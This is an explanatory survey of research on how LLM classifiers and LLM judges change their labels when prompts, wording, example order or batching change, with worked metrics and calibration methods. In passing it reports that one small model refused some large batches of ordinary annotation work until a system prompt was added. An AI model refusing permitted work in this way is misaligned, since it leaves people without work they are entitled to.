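# Prompt Sensitivity and Prompt Overfitting in LLM Classifiers

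## What is an LLM classifier, and what does its prompt control?

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Building one used to mean collecting many labelled texts and fitting a statistical model to them. A large language model (LLM), which has learned from huge quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, can classify texts without this step. Someone writes an instruction ("Decide whether this message is a complaint. Answer yes or no"), places a message under it, and takes the model's answer as the label. An LLM used this way is an LLM classifier, and its prompt is the instruction together with everything else the model receives. The model's parameters don't change, so only the prompt adapts it to the task.

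This makes classifiers cheap to build and easy to change, but it also creates two problems. Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words may produce different labels, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. And a prompt refined on a small set of labelled texts may score better on those texts than on others, which is prompt overfitting.

People commonly use LLM classifiers for content moderation and fraud screening. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 105 decision tasks, including phishing detection and safety moderation. Social scientists use LLM classifiers in place of human annotators. For example, *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) used a model to label whether US senators' tweets used populist rhetoric and which issue British survey respondents thought most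 important. In safety testing, a classifier that labels another model's outputs is called an LLM judge. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, then returns "safe" or "unsafe". People use these verdicts to rank models and make deployment decisions.

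### What goes into the prompt

Most LLM systems separate the system prompt, which gives the instructions that stay the same for every text, from the user prompt, which contains the text to label. For a complaint classifier, the system prompt might be: "You sort messages from customers of a phone company. A complaint is a message that expresses dissatisfaction with a product or service. A question about how something works is not a complaint. Answer with one word, complaint or other." This prompt includes context, a definition of a complaint, a rule for a borderline case and the answer format. The author may add few-shot examples, which are labelled messages that show what counts as a complaint. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. In research, the definitions often come from a codebook, the written rules that human annotators follow.

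The definition matters a good deal. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives a small example in which a model rated how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. The first prompt gave the scale and the context but didn't define "specific". On ten conversations, the model matched the expert rating three times and was one point too high the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.222. The model explained one of its wrong ratings by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it had counted two qualities that the researchers meant to exclude. Revising the system prompt to address such disagreements eventually raised alpha to 0.894.

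The prompt also sets how much evidence a label requires. Weng and colleagues gave five judges a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy. Both versions covered the same risks, but the strict one used the phrase "any violation" and the lenient one used "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. The labels should change in this case because the two policies require different amounts of evidence. Prompt sensitivity concerns only equivalent prompts, which a competent reader would understand as requests for the same classification.

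### How the model's output becomes a label

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Having processed the prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

P(token *i* | prompt) = exp(**w**ᵢ · **h**) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ · **h**)

Here **h** is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the whole prompt, **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights for token *i*, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Fang and colleagues compare this to logistic regression in which the model computes the features instead of the researcher choosing them. The prompt enters the formula only through **h**. Rewording an instruction generally changes **h**, which changes the probabilities of "yes" and "no", though perhaps by very little.

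One way to get a label is to stop here and read those probabilities directly. For open models, Chen and colleagues give each option a short label (A and B, or yes and no), end the prompt where the answer would begin, and rescale the label probabilities to sum to 1. If "yes" has probability 0.54 and "no" 0.36, the rescaled values are 0.60 and 0.40, and the label is "yes". This label-token readout also gives a score, which lets the user move the decision threshold, as *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out. For example, a company short of staff could flag only messages that score above 0.8.

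Rescaling the label probabilities can hide how small they were, though. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared full instructions with minimal prompts that contained no instruction and, for ordinary text classification, no list of labels. Under the minimal prompts, the label tokens had probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, and the most probable tokens were unrelated to the task. A method that only compares the labels with each other still returns an answer in this case, but the answer may be close to random. Labels longer than one token need extra work. For example, a bank's labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined" start with the same token, so that token cannot distinguish them. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) solves this by arranging all the labels in a tree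 and running the model along its branches.

Some systems supply the probabilities in other ways. Chen and colleagues asked closed commercial models to write a probability for each option. They also tested newer models, such as Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API, that return a distribution over the options in a single pass without generating text. Across 87 tasks, Jev labelled 72.6% of questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for GPT-6 Luna, a fast conventional model. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, reached 81.1% at about 70 times the cost of a fast model.

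The other common method is to let the model write an answer and have a program, called a parser, extract the label. Pecher and colleagues used a parser that searched the generated text for the label words and assigned a label only if it found exactly one. With minimal prompts, this often did worse than guessing because the models continued the input text, adding another sentence to a film review instead of answering "positive" or "negative".

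Parsing can fail even when the prompt is clear. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare two answers and finish with a verdict, and about 24% of the verdicts could not be extracted. The model had started repeating itself and hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, probably because Ayyagari had allowed it very little reasoning. Structured output, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed format, cut the failures to nearly zero. How failures are counted can change a result more than the prompt's wording does. When Weng and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with reworded policies, 7.6% of verdicts flipped beyond the rate for plain reruns. Counting every unreadable answer as a flip raised that to 26.6%.

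For this reason the thing to evaluate is the whole labelling pipeline: model, prompt, examples, settings and parser.

### Scoring two prompts on the same messages

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer messages, and people have labeled 120 of them as complaints. These human labels are the reference labels. Two equivalent prompts, A and B, each flag 100 messages as complaints. Both flag the same 60 real complaints and miss the other 60. Each also flags 40 ordinary messages that the other does not.

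| | B flags | B does not flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A flags** | 60 (all complaints) | 40 (no complaints) |
| **A does not flag** | 40 (no complaints) | 860 (60 complaints) |

Four of the measures below compare one prompt's labels with the reference labels, and they have the same values for prompts A and B. Flip rate and Cohen's kappa compare A's labels with B's.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
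| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all messages with the right label | (60 + 840) / 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are complaints | 60 / 100 | 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of complaints that the prompt flags | 60 / 120 | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50) | 0.55 |
| Flip rate | Share of messages that A and B label differently | (40 + 40) / 1,000 | 8% |
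| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between A and B beyond chance | (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) | 0.56 |

Accuracy makes the classifier look better than any other metric in the table. Because complaints are rare, a classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.88. Precision and recall give a better idea of what the company gets. Of the flagged messages, 40% are false alarms, and the classifier misses half the complaints.

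Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for agreement. A and B agree on 920 messages, but two labellers who each flagged 10% of messages at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of all messages. Kappa is the agreement above that chance level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above that level. It can also be computed between a single prompt's labels and the reference labels, and here that value is 0.49.

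The two prompts have the same accuracy and flag the same number of messages, but they disagree on 80. Switching from A to B replaces 40 of the 100 flagged messages that the employee answers. Accuracy doesn't determine how often two prompts disagree. With two labels, exactly one prompt is wrong whenever they disagree, so the flip rate between two equally accurate prompts can lie anywhere from zero to the sum of their error rates. Two prompts with 90% accuracy might agree on all 1,000 messages or disagree on as many as 200.

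Changing an LLM classifier's prompt can change many of its answers while barely affecting its accuracy. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave open models multiple-choice medical questions under varied prompt structures, for instance with the options in a different order. Accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but the answers to more than half the questions changed under at least one variation. That share grows with the number of variations, so it is not the flip rate between two prompts, and several of the models are old and scored barely above guessing. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger model on a different task. GPT-4.1 judged pairs of chatbot answers under a default set of instructions and seven alternatives. Setups with close overall scores could differ substantially on individual items, and only 162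 of 496 items kept the same outcome under all eight. Some of the changes on the other items would have happened on a rerun with the same prompt.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

A model can label the same text differently when someone runs the same prompt twice, so some changes in labels have nothing to do with wording. Part of this variation is deliberate. Many systems draw the next token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness they allow. At temperature 0, the system should always pick the most probable token, but small differences in how shared hardware carries out the arithmetic can still change the result. Some models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

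Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. Between two identical runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least stable judge reached 9.7%. Verdicts change mainly on close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev five times on the same grading task, and every verdict that changed was on an item whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that this kind of noise barely affects token probabilities near 0 or 1.

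Run-to-run variation and prompt sensitivity both show up as changed labels. To separate them, Weng and colleagues reran each judge on an identical policy and measured how often its verdicts changed. They then subtracted that rate from the flip rate under reworded policies that three annotators had certified as equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 6.3% of its verdicts on reruns, and rewording added nothing to that. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.7% on reruns, but rewording added 3.6 percentage points. So how often a judge changes its verdicts on reruns doesn't show how sensitive it is to wording. Without the subtraction, a third judge, GPT-5.4 mini, would have looked the least stable of the original four because it flipped on 7–9% of items after each rewording, but 6.8% of its verdicts changed on reruns anyway.

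Neither fault implies overfitting. If the company wrote prompts A and B before anyone looked at a reference label, 0.90 is a fair estimate for both. On a fresh batch of similar messages, both prompts should score roughly 0.90 and still disagree about 8% of the time. Noise in individual verdicts can also cancel out in aggregate. The main judge in Ayyagari's study changed 4.9% of its verdicts between runs on the Arena-Hard benchmark, yet its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs.

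A prompt can be overfit even when the classifier's labels are stable. Suppose the company tunes its prompt on 100 messages from March. Every message in the sample that mentions a refund happens to be a complaint, so someone adds the rule "treat any mention of a refund as a complaint". The rule is so clear that rerunning or rewording the prompt gives the same labels, and the score on the March messages goes up. In June the company launches a refund offer, customers write in to ask how to claim it, and the classifier labels all their messages as complaints. The prompt was overfit to the March messages, even though nobody trained the model on them. Choosing the best-scoring of several prompts can inflate a score in the same way, even if nobody writes a bad rule.

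A classifier free of all three faults can still be wrong. Barrie and colleagues treat stable labels as necessary for a reproducible result, but not as a guarantee of a correct one. Ganesh and colleagues give a medical example, a question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has suspected Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options. The instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

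## How much do labels change when only the instructions are reworded?

Rewording an instruction can change almost none of the labels or about a third of them. Much of the difference depends on the task. In the largest comparison below, judges were steadiest when picking the better of two texts and least steady when rating a text on a five-point scale. The model also matters, but larger models are not always steadier.

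### Twenty wordings of the same task

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested 20 equivalent prompts on 500 questions from TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. "Who wrote Hamlet?" would get the label "person", one of six labels. The prompts had the same formatting and labels and differed only in phrasing, and Liu set the temperature to 0. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled 54.6% of the questions correctly with the worst prompt and 80.8% with the best. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

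The gap between GPT-4o mini's best and worst prompts was 131 of the 500 questions, far too large to be due to sampling chance. It would be hard to predict from the prompts. The best one began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer". The worst one asked, if someone posed this question, "what kind of answer are they expecting". Both then listed the same six labels.

Liu repeated the experiment with 1,200 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Scores varied little across prompts, from 0.755 to 0.770 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.692 to 0.721 for Llama. Liu concludes that models are steadier when they can rely on stored knowledge than when they have to interpret a question.

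The scoring method partly explains that steadiness. Liu gave partial credit for near misses, so a rating one step off earned about 0.8. On this balanced set, a classifier that gave every statement the same middle rating would score about 0.70, roughly what Llama scored under every prompt. When Liu counted only exact matches, accuracy fell to about 30%. Any two prompts gave the same rating to only 46–71% of the statements, so many labels changed even though the average score was stable.

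### Separating rewording from rerunning

Liu's agreement figures include any label changes that a plain rerun would have caused. Like Weng and colleagues, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) subtracted those changes in *JudgeSense*, which tested 25 LLM judges. Their benchmark has 880 human-labelled items across four judging tasks. Each judge labelled an item twice under one instruction, then once under a reworded one. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?"

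On the factual statements, Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave the same answer when the instruction was repeated exactly, but its agreement fell to 95.6% of items when the instruction was reworded, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. The table shows this drop for each task, averaged over judges and for three of the judges separately.

| Task | Answer | Average cost (points) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3 8B |
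| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 | 33.2 |
| Is this statement correct? | yes or no | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 | 1.9 | no result | 5.8 |
| Which passage answers the query better? | A or B | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The averages leave out any judge that agreed with itself on less than 90% of a task's items. Rewording can't lower a very noisy judge's agreement much further, so the subtraction would make that judge look insensitive to wording.

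Coherence ratings are unusually sensitive to rewording, but much of the extra sensitivity comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the average loss from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point. Rewording therefore matters much less to someone who only needs to know whether a summary is good or bad than to someone who reports the exact rating.

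The evidence is weaker for the two tasks with the smallest losses. Several of the judges come from the same developer and may share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count them as independent evidence. With that correction, they could establish a loss of more than 2 points, the smallest they considered practically important, only for coherence and factual correctness.

Confirming that two instructions ask for the same thing is also hard. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated every judge's disagreement. They now automatically check the instructions for such errors, but nobody independently rated whether the 40 pairs of wordings are equivalent.

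Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had three annotators rate how far pairs of judging prompts asked for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so a few pairs may have differed in more than wording. The researchers then ran an original prompt and four paraphrases on five models. They counted each prompt as a labeller and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers. Five runs of one prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in their results by model and task, although they give 0.24 in the text.

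Agreement was higher when judges had something concrete to check. Kappa was 0.69 when they assessed whether the supplied evidence supported an answer and 0.47 when they compared an answer with a correct one. It was between 0.26 and 0.39 when they judged qualities of a conversation, such as whether a reply was interesting, and 0.28 for open-ended answers.

Rewording can also change the majority verdict across repeated runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Ten questions is a very small sample, and the second prompt changed the method as well as the wording by telling the judge to work step by step. Variation between runs could also explain some of the changes. In Yagubyan's main experiment, an average of 13.6%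 of verdicts under a single prompt differed from the majority for that question. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 runs matches a majority of 50 about 97% of the time. At that rate, rerunning the judges without changing the prompt would reverse roughly one of the 20 majority verdicts.

### Are stronger models steadier?

Newer models are sometimes less sensitive to rewording. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest average loss of the 16 judges for which Bellibatlu and colleagues had usable results on all four tasks. Kimi K3, another recent model, lost 7.2 points on coherence, well under the average. But Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 points on the same task, about as much as the average judge. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were not reliably less sensitive either. The models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points respectively on factual correctness, and 3.2, 0.4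 and 3.6 points on relevance.

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) compared five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models had to answer yes, no or neither. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences more to alignment strategies and reasoning design than to model size. They may be right, but a comparison of five models that differ in many ways can't separate these causes.

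Subasic and colleagues measured agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which doesn't show how often either model changes its own answer when the prompt changes. The two models agreed closely on objective tasks (a kappa of 0.82) and poorly on summaries (0.25). The researchers take this as a sign that more powerful models have not solved the problem, but GPT-5.1 could be perfectly stable on summaries and still disagree with GPT-4o.

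Weng and colleagues' result for GPT-5.6 Sol is still the most reassuring for a recent model, but it covers only safety policies.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models and dropped three flagship models because of their cost. Liu's 26-point range comes from a small 2024 model, so it's a poor guide to what a current flagship would do on the same questions.

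### Which parts of the instruction matter most?

Some of the largest reported effects combine several changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts in outcomes of 12 to 85 percentage points in annotation tasks from business research. That range covers the concept's definition, the context, the phrasing and the choice of model, so it is weak evidence about wording alone. Among the parts researchers have varied more or less separately, formatting and the required output format produced the biggest changes.

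Sclar and colleagues (2024) produced the classic result on formatting by changing features such as casing, spacing and separators. In the extreme case that Liu cites, accuracy ranged from 0.036 to 0.804. This is a worst case, and the models are now at least two years old, but the result did a lot to convince researchers that small prompt details are worth testing.

The output format can break even when the model's choice of label doesn't change. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, with the label, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. For seven of the models, the original prompt and a paraphrase produced the same label for 83–96% of articles. That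 is close to the 88–98% of articles that kept one label through three runs of the original prompt, so rewording had little effect on the labels themselves. (The eighth model, Olmo 3 7B, was unstable even on reruns.)

The JSON formatting was much more fragile than the labels. Llama 3 8B returned a readable JSON object for 95% of articles under the original prompt and for 15% under one of the paraphrases. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 99% to 31%. In one example the model left out the square brackets around the list of key phrases. Maiti and Chowdhury recovered the labels by searching the text more loosely, but a strict parser would have discarded most of them. Anyone who loses many labels after rewording a prompt should check the raw answers before concluding that the model's classifications have changed.

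Replacing words with synonyms seems to matter more than rearranging a sentence. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (*Same Meaning, Different Scores*, 2026) made both kinds of change to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and ran it on 23 models. Synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, compared with 1.64 points for changes in sentence structure, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. The effects were closer on a reading test, where synonyms lowered F1 by 3.38 points and structural changes lowered it by 2.72.

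Kostić and colleagues reworded the test questions and answers rather than the instructions, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about classifiers. Some of the synonyms also replaced established terms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might also slow down someone who knows psychology. The accuracy loss on this test grew with model size, probably in part because the weakest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B, which answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, lost 0.9 points, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.7 points from 86.1%.

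Renaming a category from "complaint" to "grievance" in a classification prompt may change more labels than reordering the sentence around it, because "grievance" suggests a more serious matter. Prompts that differ by such a synonym are only roughly equivalent.

Giving the model a persona has no dependable effect. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open models on four kinds of political text: speeches in EU ministers' debates, sentences about climate change, economic news and speeches in New Zealand's parliament. They compared a standard prompt with one that began "You are an expert political scientist and data annotator". The persona improved performance in some combinations of model and task and reduced it in others. Asking the models to reason step by step had similarly inconsistent effects. The models ran with their default randomness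 settings, so some of this variation may be due to chance differences between runs.

McLaren and colleagues also found that a different model led on each of the four tasks, so a prompting tip from one project may not work in another. Subasic and colleagues similarly found that no surface feature of a judge's prompt consistently raised agreement between models. The features they compared included whether the prompt gave the judge a role, how it phrased the instruction and how it specified the output.

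Liu's experiment offers some evidence on tone, since half of the 20 prompts were formal and half conversational. With GPT-4o mini, the formal prompts averaged 73.7% accuracy and the conversational ones 69.9%. That gap of about four points is small next to the 18 points between the best and worst formal prompts, so choosing a formal tone would not have ruled out a bad prompt.

The order of the options is a known problem for judges that compare two answers. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o mini preferred answer A on 21 of 29 questions, but it had also written the A answers, so it may have favoured its own style rather than the position. Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the two effects by showing each pair in both orders. Their judges chose the first option a median of 51.8% of the time on relevance and 50.4% on preference. Most of these judges therefore had little overall bias towards either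 position, although individual verdicts may still have changed with the order. Neither study tested the order of a list of topic labels, which is the more common case for a classifier.

Placement is the least studied part. The experiments in this section don't isolate the effect of moving the same instruction from the user message to the system prompt. In JudgeSense, placement sometimes changed along with wording. The query started 9% of the way through the template in one relevance instruction and 46% of the way through in another. Some of the effect attributed to wording in JudgeSense may therefore come from the position of the text.

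Labelling many texts in one call often changes accuracy little. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026, *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 expert-labelled tweets, sending between 1 and 1,000 tweets per call. With up to 100 tweets per call, six of the models stayed within 2 points of their single-tweet accuracy, while the cost fell by more than 80%. At 250 tweets or more, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points, partly because many of their answers were unreadable. GPT-5 nano also refused some of the large batches until the researchers added a system prompt.

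The effect of batching depended on the task. Models did worst at judging whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation, where most lost 5 to 9 points at 1,000 tweets per call. Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in batches, perhaps because they could see the other tweets. Pipal and colleagues also asked for several labels per tweet in a single prompt. With up to ten labels, every model except GPT-5 nano lost at most 2.2 points, and with 25 labels, most models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. Padding a four-label prompt to the length of the 25-label one did no harm, so the loss came from the extra categories rather than the longer prompt.

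A model's accuracy can stay steady while its labels change. In tests by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy at any batch size. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the same model through an agent tool that sent items in batches of fifty. On coherence ratings, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across two wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. Batching may not be the only cause, because the tool also gave no access to the temperature setting and rating summaries is harder than labelling tweets. A project that needs the same label for the same text every time should measure label agreement before using larger batches to save money.

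## How do the choice, order and number of examples change the labels?

A classifier's labels can change with the choice, order and number of examples in its prompt. These effects were very large in GPT-3. In recent models they often amount to a few points of accuracy, but some open models still lose ten points or more when someone reorders the examples or adds a few more.

### Three biases in GPT-3

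In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then had it label new reviews. They drew ten sets of four reviews and tried each set in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best known result. With one pair of examples, accuracy was 88.5% in one order and 51.3% in the other.

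Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often in the examples. It also favoured the label nearest the end of the prompt, which could outweigh the first bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured label words that are common in its training text. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

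The biases mostly shifted the model's scores without changing their order. Under one prompt, GPT-3 gave positive reviews higher scores than negative ones, but many negative reviews scored above 0.5, so it labelled them positive. Moving the threshold to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

### Contextual calibration

Finding the right threshold normally takes labelled texts. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method that takes none, contextual calibration. The user keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the text to be labelled with an empty one, such as "N/A". An empty text gives no reason to prefer either label, so any preference must come from the prompt or the model. The user then divides each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

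q(label) = [p(label | text) / p(label | empty)] / Σ [p(label′ | text) / p(label′ | empty)]

Suppose a classifier gives the empty text 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those of the empty text gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 for positive and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333 for negative. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.39 and 0.61. The label changes from positive to negative because the review scored lower for positive than the empty text did. With two labels, this correction is the same as moving the threshold for positive from 0.5 to 0.7.

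The table shows the average accuracy over five random sets of four examples, before and after calibration.

| Task | GPT-3 version | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (2 labels) | 2.7 billion parameters | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Film reviews (2 labels) | 175 billion | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| News topics (4 labels) | 2.7 billion | 43.3% | 71.1% |
| News topics (4 labels) | 175 billion | 61.0% | 85.9% |
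| Question types (6 labels) | 2.7 billion | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Question types (6 labels) | 175 billion | 60.2% | 69.7% |

For the larger model on news topics, calibration also cut the standard deviation across example sets from 10.9 points to 1.3.

The method needs label probabilities, so it cannot correct a pipeline that returns only written answers. Its accuracy also depends on the choice of empty text. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, using "the" gave 69.1% accuracy and "the man." gave 79.4%, compared with 66.5% without calibration. Giving an empty text equal scores for every label is only a convention, and the resulting threshold may not be the one a company wants if, for example, 12% of its messages are complaints.

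Calibration doesn't remove the effect of order either. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that calibration greatly raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy, but that accuracy still varied widely between orders. The paper also tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Good orders didn't carry over from one model to another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the next smaller one. The rankings of orders for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

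Most of the bad orders led the model to give far too many texts the same label. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to pick orders without labelled data. The model writes its own sample texts and labels them under each order, and the method keeps the order that spreads the labels most evenly. This gave an average relative improvement in performance of 13% across eleven classification tasks. The method suits balanced tasks better than the complaint classifier, where an even spread of labels would be wrong.

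### Do the labels in the examples have to be right?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested which parts of an example matter. The study used six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification.

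Other changes usually hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered the scores of most model set-ups by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels exist, what the texts look like and how to format the answer. Correct labels still helped in some cases. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

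Random labels are still a mixture of labels, and later work showed that the mixture matters. In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) reproduced the random-label result and then gave six small open models eight examples with the same label. In one task, the models classified descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", five of the models got 0–1% of the dog descriptions right and the sixth got 12%. With balanced labels, the six models got 51–86% right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" to 0% when all eight were.

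Ming Liu also used nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex" as the example labels. Four base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. Calibration only partly fixed this kind of failure, leaving a gap of 40 points. One instruction-tuned model had a gap of only 18 points when Ming Liu used its normal chat format, so the collapse is an extreme case for the chat models most people use as classifiers.

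Examples picked at random can easily all have the same label. If 12% of messages are complaints and someone picks four at random, the chance that none is a complaint is 0.88⁴, or about 60%. With eight examples it is still 36%. When there are more categories than examples, some categories will have no example. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), which sorts academic citations into six types, notes that three examples leave half the types without one.

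Showing the same number of examples from each category ensures that every label appears in the prompt, and can help with rare labels. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, compared this with random sampling on tweets labelled with four emotions. Optimism was the rarest, at 9%. Across five arrangements of the balanced examples, the F1 score for optimism rose from 0.568 to between 0.597 and 0.633 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.439 to between 0.481 and 0.505 for Mixtral 8x7B. It hardly changed for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.619 to between 0.616 and 0.637.

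The balance of labels among the examples can also bias an LLM judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studies a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on answers to questions about videos. The researchers put four worked examples in the prompt and varied the number of "yes" verdicts from one to three, keeping the order fixed. They describe the resulting bias as directional rather than symmetric, so too many "yes" examples and too many "no" examples don't simply have opposite effects.

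Examples don't reliably correct a model's existing preference. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash infer students' learning styles from their chats with an AI tutor. Both models already favoured the "sensing" style over the "intuitive" one, and adding examples made this worse. With examples, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 sensing students and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Between the "active" and "reflective" styles, the examples reversed GPT-4o's preference. Accuracy alone would hide the failure on intuitive students, as it did with the rare complaints.

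### Does order still matter in newer models?

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each task, it drew ten sets of examples and ran each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points when the order changed and 2.25 points when the examples changed. With a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten random orders would typically differ by about six points. That is far less than the 39-point gap in GPT-3, but larger than many of the differences people use to choose between prompts.

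GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than most of the small open models, with a standard deviation of 2.34 points. Some of that spread may be ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-5 models don't let users set the temperature to 0. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model because of the cost, so their results don't cover the strongest models.

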